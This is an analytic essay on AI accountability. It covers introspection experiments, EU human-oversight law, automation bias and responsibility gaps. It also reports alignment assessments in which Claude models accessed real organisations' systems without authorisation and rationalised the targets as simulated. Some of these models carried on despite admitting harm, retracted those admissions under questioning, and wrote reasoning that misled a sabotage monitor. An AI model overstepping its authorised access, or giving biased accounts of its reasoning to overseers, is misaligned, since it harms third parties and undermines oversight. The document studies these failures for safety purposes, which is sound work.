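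In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) put concepts into a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept such as text in capital letters, added it while the model was answering something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time at the best setting, and almost never reported an injected thought when he had injected nothing. He counted only cases where the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have picked up the concept from its own earlier words.

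In a variation on this experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The model's reply therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. But anyone who can alter that state can also get the model to claim an act that was not its own.

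A success rate of 20% at the best setting is far too low for the bank to rely on. The experiments also concern single concepts and simple preferences, so they do not show whether a model can report why it did something after hours of work.

### Anthropic's assessment of four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) addresses that harder question. In four incidents, Claude models working on cybersecurity exercises gained unauthorised access to the systems of real outside organisations. A configuration error had made those systems reachable, although the prompts stated that the models had no internet access.

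When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. It said Claude seemed to have acted against real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on the chains of thought, in which Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September the company withdrew this explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had not yet run the experiments.

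The later assessment concentrates on three of the models: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model. The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, has had only a preliminary review. Anthropic used four methods, and their results do not always agree.

### What the models wrote and answered

The researchers first read the model's chains of thought. Mythos 5 treated incoming evidence as part of a simulation in 72% of its actions, and in another 27% it ignored the question of whether the evidence was simulated. It clearly recognised signs of the real internet only three times, about 1%. The researchers then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems.

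That gap is striking but not quite a fair measure of bias, because the prompt had told the original that it had no internet access and the copies knew nothing of this. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to change her mind. Suppose the model began 95% sure that its surroundings were simulated, and each new sign was four times as likely on the real internet. After n signs, the odds that the internet was real would be

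4ⁿ : 19

One sign would raise the probability from 5% to 17%, three to 77%, and four to 93%. Given the instruction, the first few misreadings are therefore excusable, but hundreds are not, unless the signs all share a common explanation. A perfect replica of the internet would be such an explanation, and the internal research model did conclude that it was in one.

Follow-up questions give better evidence of bias. The researchers paused the record at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and collected its answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the harmful plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that possibility. About 180 actions later, the figure was around 15%, and it was near zero when the model carried out the plan. An initial expectation cannot explain this decline, because evidence that the internet was real increased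 over the same period.

The answers also depended on details that should have been irrelevant. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged to justify continuing, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

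Both methods depend on the model reporting accurately, and wording affects the results. A vague question such as "What's going on?" often got a different reply from a pointed one about the internet. Even so, Anthropic says it trusts these two methods most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That is reasonable for learning what a model will say, but Anthropic's retraction suggests that researchers who want to know what a model believed should give more weight to experiments that do not rely on its reports.

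### Rerunning the models with different evidence

In the third method, researchers return to a point in the record, edit what the model has just seen, and let it continue. They repeat this many times and count how often the model takes the same kind of action. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test with the mouse.

| Change to the record | Mythos 5 went on | Opus 4.7 went on |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 45% | About 69% |
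| More signs that the system was real | About 45% | About 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | – | About 23% |
| A direct statement | 0% by the same route, when told that the system was live | 0%, when told that access was prohibited |

The figures for the two models count different acts, so they can be compared within a column but not between columns. In the second row, the extra signs that the target was real raised the share of Mythos 5's chains of thought saying it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often. In one rerun, it wrote that the system looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

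A single unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by the same route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder about the scope of the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction it would otherwise follow.

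Opus 4.7 had recognised from the start that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so further proof that it was real made no difference. When researchers added the notice denying permission, the model continued in 23% of reruns instead of 69%, and nearly all of its remaining activity was only reading. A firmer note from the operator stopped it altogether. The model's stated reason for acting, that the target was in scope, therefore seems to be one of the reasons it acted on.

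It was also a bad reason. Opus 4.7 questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system, it admitted every time that it had no such permission.

An experiment on the internal research model showed that written reasoning can affect what a model does. In the original run, the model eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but when researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. They then wrote the first words of its reasoning themselves. The model stopped in every rerun when they wrote that the environment was real, in 14% when they wrote a neutral opening, and in none when they wrote that the environment was simulated.

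Reruns have weaknesses too. A second model simulates the replies from outside systems, and the model under test may detect the simulation. The record also contains the harmful steps the model has already taken, which may make further ones more likely. These problems affect all the conditions in much the same way, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Reading the activations

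Anthropic's fourth method is to look for mismatches between a model's words and its internal state. One tool translates the model's activations into a paragraph of English. Another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word, such as "probably". In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced text suggesting that the environment was real, although the chain of thought contained no doubt that it was simulated.

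The tool also described some of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations, but only 103 of 2,430 (about 4%) met the researchers' standard for a stable signal. Anthropic's innocent explanation for these is that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a tool that reports "building a justification" may just be describing the text. The tool can also produce false descriptions. These results add a little support to the reruns, but would not by themselves establish that Mythos 5 concealed what it knew.

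Mythos 5's stated reasons misled a monitor that Anthropic used to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor, itself a Claude model, read transcripts offline and flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. OpenAI found that reading the reasoning helps a monitor, but this case is an exception because the reasoning was biased.

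### Acting against its own answer

In a separate incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 acted against a real software maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

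Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to that summary, which said or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With each edited version, they let the model carry on with the task and separately asked it directly whether carrying on would harm a real person.

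Mythos 5 usually answered that the action would be harmful and out of scope when given about four clarifications, yet it still carried on in every run when given all 16. It carried on in three of 25 runs when the researchers added a section to the summary telling it in capitals not to attack. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm.

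The result depends somewhat on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never went ahead, but it more often raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test, so it may have held back because it suspected it was being observed.

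Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, was that the maintainer's project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers' projects do. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the actual year. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Incompetence alone should sometimes have produced errors in the other direction, and Mythos 5 made more of these bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did.

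In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the harmful act in 60% of runs. When it stopped short, the main reason it gave was usually a practical obstacle, while Claude Opus 5 more often wrote that the act was harmful or outside its task. A developer who saw only that both models had stopped would miss this difference, and Mythos 5 can be expected to go ahead once the obstacle is gone.

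### Belief, reason and intention

On List's account, Mythos 5 believed that its targets were simulated only if that belief made a difference to what it did. The extra signs that the targets were real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. Perhaps the signs changed only the text and not how the model represented the target. Or perhaps the model did represent the target as possibly real, but gave this little weight against finishing the task. Doubting that a target is real and not caring whether it is could lead to the same action. The unambiguous line did stop Mythos 5, which shows that it was not wholly indifferent, but this does not settle which description fits the other runs.

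Asking the model about harm in a separate question also doesn't show whether it was considering harm while it acted. The question puts harm into the model's input, so the answer shows only that the model can recognise harm when prompted. In the institute's replays, only 11% to 57% of the runs that went ahead contained any explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model. People also know things they don't have in mind, but a person who has just said that an act would injure a stranger usually can't lose that thought as completely as a model can when the next run starts without the question.

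A log of a model's stated reasons could therefore be accurate about why the model acted on its conclusion but misleading about how it reached that conclusion, so an investigator has to test the two steps separately. The internal research model's conclusion does seem to have led to its act, because writing "real" or "simulated" at the start of its reasoning determined whether it stopped. The fault was in the step from evidence to conclusion.

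Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured conclusions that let a model complete its task, whether or not the evidence supports them. Consistent with this, Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5 with more varied alignment training, which included impossible tasks where only giving up earned a reward, scored better on a test of biased reasoning. But the milder forms of bias did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic has not found a single cause. A habit of treating situations as simulations could also contribute, because many training environments are simulations.

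Mythos 5 tried one way after another to finish its assigned task over hundreds of actions, which is good evidence that it intended to finish it, at least in the functional sense. Anthropic found no goal beyond the task and no attempt to hide what the models had done, so there is little reason to think that any of them set out to harm strangers. The remaining charge is that they continued despite recognising a risk, which Anthropic calls recklessness. The evidence for this is stronger where the risk appears in the model's own reasoning, as in "proceeding regardless", than where it appears only in answers to later questions.

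The bank can apply the same method to its refusal without settling what its agent believes. It could restore the agent's record to the moment before the refusal, add the missing payslip, and run the agent 100 times. If refusals fell from 84 to five, the payslip mattered, as stated in the log. If the agent still refused 80 times, the loan officer should try changing other things, starting with the postcode. The bank can do this only if it has kept the whole record and still has access to the same version of the model, because a newer version might treat the file differently.

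## Does a human reviewer make the decision a human one?

Rerunning an agent 100 times to check one refusal takes skill and complete records. Most organisations use a simpler safeguard and have a person look at the output before it takes effect. The AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, and under the GDPR and the British test, a decision can stop counting as automated if a reviewer is involved. Some of the clearest experiments on whether reviewers improve decisions come from radiology.

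### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out a duty that falls mainly on the provider. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

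- (a) Understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong. A clerk at the bank should know, for example, that the model learned only from people who had received loans.
- (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the model is accurate, a score of 19% means that about 19 in 100 similar applicants would default, not that this one will.
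- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar. This matters more for an agent that sends letters than for a model that only calculates a score.

Only one part of Article 14 requires people to confirm individual outputs. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A bank could therefore comply with the article without having a clerk approve each refusal.

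Deployers have a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The European Union regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, including those in both of these articles, also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

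### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

The Act requires "effective" oversight but doesn't define "effective". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a person can reliably reduce risks only if four conditions hold, and matches these conditions to the clauses of Article 14.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Matching clauses | How the bank's clerk could lack it |
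|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change the outcome | (d), (e) | A manager reverses every override |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would avert it | (a), (c), partly (b) | The clerk sees the score but not the file |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and follow it through | (d), (e), partly (b) | The clerk is exhausted after seven hours of approvals |
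| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk | No direct match | The clerk's bonus depends on closing files quickly |

The last row is an understandable gap in the law, because regulators can check what a company does more easily than what its clerks want. Sterz and colleagues also point out that clause (c) covers the system's output but no clause mentions its input. A clerk could interpret the 19% correctly and still not know that one of the applicant's two missed payments fell on a day when the bank's website was down.

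On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, and self-control is the guidance control that Fischer and Ravizza describe. An effective reviewer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. So a clerk who does not meet all of the first three conditions is not responsible for failing to prevent a wrongful refusal, even if the clerk's name is on the letter.

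### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far radiologists follow AI suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
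|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, a very experienced radiologist would rate about 71% of the 40 scans correctly, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion. An inexperienced radiologist would get about 62%, which is worse than copying every suggestion.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate. They also compared reading with right suggestions to reading with wrong ones, not to unaided reading. A more accurate system would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers might catch a smaller share of them. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system usually works well, because it is then rational to attend to something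 else.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, reports a more encouraging result for experts. Nine readers assessed brain scans from 20 cases both with and without AI. When the AI flagged aneurysms that were not there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readings in each group, this is weak evidence that experience makes people immune to automation bias, especially since it affected even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study.

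Wrong suggestions can also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which median sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at those cases less often and for less time. So they may have gathered less evidence in the first place, rather than examining the scan and then deferring to the AI.

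Outside medicine, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. If a bank makes clerks write a report when they override an AI system but not when they approve its decision, they will therefore probably override it less often, even when an override is justified.

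*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. The combination tended to outperform the people alone where they were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. This is awkward for oversight rules, because a bank usually buys a scoring model hoping it will predict defaults better than its clerks do. A clerk with a model could still outperform a clerk without one, though, because the review compared the combination with whichever did better alone.

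### Which aids reduce over-reliance?

Explanations can reduce over-reliance or increase it. In a pilot study on mammograms, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, readers were wrong 72% of the time after a wrong suggestion, and diagnostic error did not differ significantly between the experimental groups. Readers who received explanations often consulted a heatmap of the image but made little use of the numerical explanations. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. But Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an answer much easier to check.

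That last result suggests that the bank should show its clerks the dates of the missed payments beside a record of the website's outages, which would let them find the mistake in seconds. The line "main factor: missed payments" makes the refusal sound reasonable but gives them nothing to check.

Warnings may do little by themselves. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A provider that relies on a warning to satisfy clause (b) may therefore make clerks aware of automation bias without making them less prone to it.

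Changing the order of work has better support. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied on the AI less often if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. They also liked and trusted this design less. The bank could ask clerks to record a provisional decision before the score appears, but it would have to give them time to read the file.

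Sterz and colleagues also cite evidence that people get better at spotting a system's errors if they encounter some in training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases known to be wrong and ensuring that overriding the system does not harm a reviewer's career. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, a radiology society, that showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable could help, though his experiment was not designed to compare such remedies.

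### Green's review of oversight policies

Legislators mostly wrote their oversight rules without such evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some protect officials' discretion, and some require meaningful human input. He concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require.

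His second criticism is that if a human check makes an algorithm acceptable, a government agency can adopt a faulty one, point to the official who approves its outputs, and blame that official when something goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a risk score failed to make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. A person's approval would have made those decisions look safer than they were.

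Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval before adopting it. He does not propose removing the human reviewer. His proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. It is harder to apply to a private bank, which has no electorate, though a financial regulator could ask for the same evidence.

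He reads the research somewhat more pessimistically than Sterz and colleagues, who call the results mixed and cite cases in which people caught a system's errors. Reviewers can also fail by ignoring a good system. Judges in Kentucky, for instance, adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

### Forty-eight seconds per file

Even a skilled and motivated reviewer needs time. If checking a file takes five minutes, one clerk can check 96 files in a 480-minute working day. If the bank sends the clerk 600 files a day, the clerk has only 48 seconds for each.

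In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that approval becomes a formality when G/H passes some threshold, where G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given period and H is the number a person can properly verify. Here G/H is 600/96, or 6.25. They argue that above the threshold, reviewers stop verifying and rely on signals such as a row of passed checks. They define a "responsibility vacuum" as a situation where a decision takes effect and nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it.

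They add that more automated checks can make the human review worse. If the bank's software adds green ticks for identity, income and address, the clerk has more to read in the same 48 seconds and will probably spend less of that time on the payslips. The records won't show this, because an approval after five minutes of reading looks the same as one after a glance.

The argument is theoretical, and the threshold is its least convincing step. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a sudden change from real verification to ritual, but they have no data on where it happens or whether it is sudden. A clerk with 48 seconds could still notice a monthly salary typed as €300 instead of €3,000.

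The argument also fits software better than lending. Coding agents can generate changes faster than any company can hire people to check them, but the number of loan applications depends on how many people want loans. Seven clerks could review all 600 files at five minutes per file. If the bank employs only one, it has chosen to have too few reviewers and should be held responsible for that choice.

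### Sampling, escalation and oversight of the whole system

Romanchuk and Bondar assume that a person must approve every decision and that nobody is responsible for the batch as a whole. They accept that an organisation can change either arrangement, and they list three options: produce fewer decisions, make someone responsible for batches or for the system, or let the system act and treat the results as the organisation's liability.

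The simplest change is to check a random sample properly. If the model wrongly refuses 18 of the 600 applicants and the clerk spends five minutes on each of 96 random files, the sample has about a 96% chance of containing at least one wrongful refusal. If the clerk recognises only half the errors, roughly as the very experienced radiologists did, the chance of noticing at least one is still about 78%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that the model has a problem. But about 15 of the 18 people will not be in the sample, so they will stay refused unless the bank goes back through the other files.

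Escalation directs the clerk's time to selected files, such as those with scores near the 15% cutoff. People who oversee AI seem to prefer this. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or working out where the system tended to go wrong. The workshops were about designing interfaces and did not establish which approach caught more errors.

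Escalation misses cases in which the system is confident but wrong. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's debts might score 60%, far from the cutoff, and no clerk would review her application. Seeing only selected cases can also change a reviewer's standards. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists who see only scans an AI system has sorted into a higher-risk group may unconsciously change how readily they call something cancer.

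The bank can also use the type of action to decide what goes to the clerk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends limiting what an agent may do without approval, so that people save their attention for decisions that need judgment. The bank's agent could ask for payslips unsupervised but need approval to refuse an application. If the agent proposes refusals in 120 of the 600 files, the clerk has four minutes to review each one.

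Some problems don't show up in any single file. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, people check individual outputs. In systemic oversight, they monitor the system over time and redesign or retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A clerk who reads one application cannot tell that refusals in one district doubled after the supplier's last update. An analyst with a month of data can see the increase, but will not find out that a particular applicant was unable to pay because the website was down.

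Article 26 covers some of this by requiring deployers to monitor a system and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Banks count as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules of financial services law, so the duty's effect on banks depends largely on how closely financial regulators look at models.

The bank should test its clerks as well as its model. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose effectiveness must be tested directly. The bank could put 20 files with known errors into the clerks' normal work and count how many they catch. If they caught nine, their review would have missed more than half.

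### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer may take the blame for a system's errors even if the review prevents few of them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had little control over it.

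Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators inferred from another tank that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but points out that other people had designed the control room, ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and cut corners on testing valves.

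She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected after the speed sensors iced over, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes more generally how overseeing a machine erodes the skills that people need when it fails. A clerk who has approved scores for five years may no longer be able to assess a loan without one.

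When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that such a monotonous job encourages.

The four conditions help distinguish a crumple zone from ordinary negligence. If the bank gives a clerk five minutes, the full file and real authority, and the clerk approves a wrongful refusal without reading the file, the clerk deserves some blame. If the bank allows 48 seconds and discourages overrides, the clerk lacks epistemic access and perhaps causal power, so the clerk's approval is a poor defence for the bank.

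### The case for human review

A defender of human review can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that most of the experiments test reviewers on tasks where they can add the least. The radiologists in the mammography study were looking for the same thing in the same image as the supposed AI. A loan officer can learn things not included in the model's inputs, such as the website outage.

A 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, which Sterz and colleagues cite as a positive example, supports this reply. Because of a fault, software at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania showed some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and other records. One study can't establish that this extra information was the reason,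 but it suggests that a bank should use its reviewers where they have information that the model lacks.

Human review also gives the applicant somebody to persuade. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that work on oversight focuses too much on the operator's judgment and too little on whether the affected person can question and reshape the decision. Review after a complaint addresses that concern and eases the capacity problem. If 40 of the 120 refused applicants object, one clerk can spend 12 minutes on each case, with new information from the applicant, who knows it best. But people who do not realise the bank has made a mistake will not complain, so the bank still needs sampling and systemic oversight to find their cases.

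The third argument is that someone should have to answer for the refusal, as the authorial sense of choice requires. A clerk with 48 seconds can answer for it only in name. A reviewer who has read the file and has the power to change the result can answer for the individual case, and the risk manager can answer for the 15% cutoff.

The applicant would see the difference in the reply to her complaint. A reviewer who looks up the outage, disregards the payment it affected and runs the score again will get about 9.5%, and can approve the loan. A reviewer who finds no outage on that date can refuse her and explain why. A person has made the decision in both cases, but nobody has reviewed it if the reply only repeats that her estimated risk was 19%.

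## Can a harmful decision leave nobody responsible?

A clerk with 48 seconds per file cannot fairly be blamed for a wrongful refusal, but somebody else at the bank or its supplier might deserve blame. Some philosophers think that with learned systems, often nobody will deserve it. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning that somebody ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible.

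### Matthias's argument

The term goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made an argument that rests on three premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The people who make and operate a learning machine lack that knowledge and control over some of what it does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible in their place.

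So nobody is responsible for some of what these machines do. Matthias thinks society will keep using them because simpler machines cannot do the same work.

The first premise fits the way people treat ordinary products. If a man burns his house down with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users learn what a product will do from its instructions, whether written or commonly understood, and this gives them control over it.

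Machines that learn upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an advanced version of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, that keeps adjusting its walk after a family buys it. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and one day it gallops into a small child. Neither the parents nor any programmer instructed it to gallop. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes, so more careful programming could not have prevented them all.

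Matthias assumes the third premise without argument, though Keshet and Bryson would both argue for it. The second premise is more open to doubt. He says that statistical knowledge does not help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out a particular error. But people are often responsible for risks that they know only as rates. If the bank's tests show that its model wrongly refuses 3% of applicants, the bank can expect about 300 wrongful refusals in every 10,000 applications. It cannot tell in advance which applicants those will be, but a restaurant that knowingly served 300 bad oysters a year would be responsible even if it didn't know who would eat them.

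### Release as the culpable choice

Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. Other philosophers have used it to reply to him. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. The manager has no control over the car when it crashes, but does control whether the company sells it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in such decisions.

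This reply works only if releasing the system was a bad decision. Suppose the bank's clerks wrongly refused 5% of applicants and the model wrongly refuses 3%. The bank had good reason to switch, and perhaps nobody did anything wrong, yet 300 in every 10,000 applicants are still harmed.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose 2016 paper Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept Matthias's conclusion but deny that it describes a new problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. Simpson and Müller would tolerate the failures of learned systems too, if engineers had made the risk as low as technically feasible, both overall and for each person. Matthias himself says that nobody is responsible when a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, and that society bears the cost. He needs to explain why a learning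 machine's accidents are worse, and his main reason seems to be that there will be more and more of them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that "as low as technically feasible" leaves too much to engineers. Courts used to rely heavily on doctors to define reasonable medical care, but moved away from this partly because professional opinion can favour the profession. A bank's modellers might honestly believe 3% is the best anyone can do, while an outsider would ask why the bank did not phone applicants before refusing them.

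### Answering without fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that a person is responsible for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they lacked knowledge or control. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver still owes the parents an answer, even if all he can say is that he did his best.

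If the lorry drives itself, its engineers, testers, compliance staff and users may all meet these two conditions. Kiener therefore thinks many people are responsible, while Matthias thinks nobody is. Both could be right, because Kiener is discussing who must answer for the harm, and Matthias's argument is most persuasive about who deserves blame. Having many people who must answer may still not help the parents much if each person they ask refers them to the next.

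Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a set of flexible practices that can extend to new kinds of machine, which challenges the premise that Matthias left undefended. The robot dog's manufacturer can trace the collision to the gait the dog learned and retrain the dog. That achieves one purpose of blame, preventing a recurrence, but the dog cannot understand why the parents are angry.

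How much that matters depends on what responsibility is for. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the dispute to an older one about the place of attitudes such as resentment in a theory of responsibility. Tigard has a good case if the aim is mostly to prevent repetition, but retraining the dog is not enough if responsibility also requires someone it makes sense to resent.

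### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that much of this debate runs several problems together, and they separate four.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Nobody could individually have foreseen or prevented a wrongful refusal |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A clerk cannot tell the applicant why the bank refused her |
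| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain itself to citizens | A welfare office relies on a supplier that keeps its method secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Engineers assume that fairness is another department's job |

Matthias's argument concerns the first. The other three can arise without a learned component, and large organisations produced versions of all four long before they used one. When welfare software failed in some US states, for example, private contractors were unable or unwilling to give the reasons.

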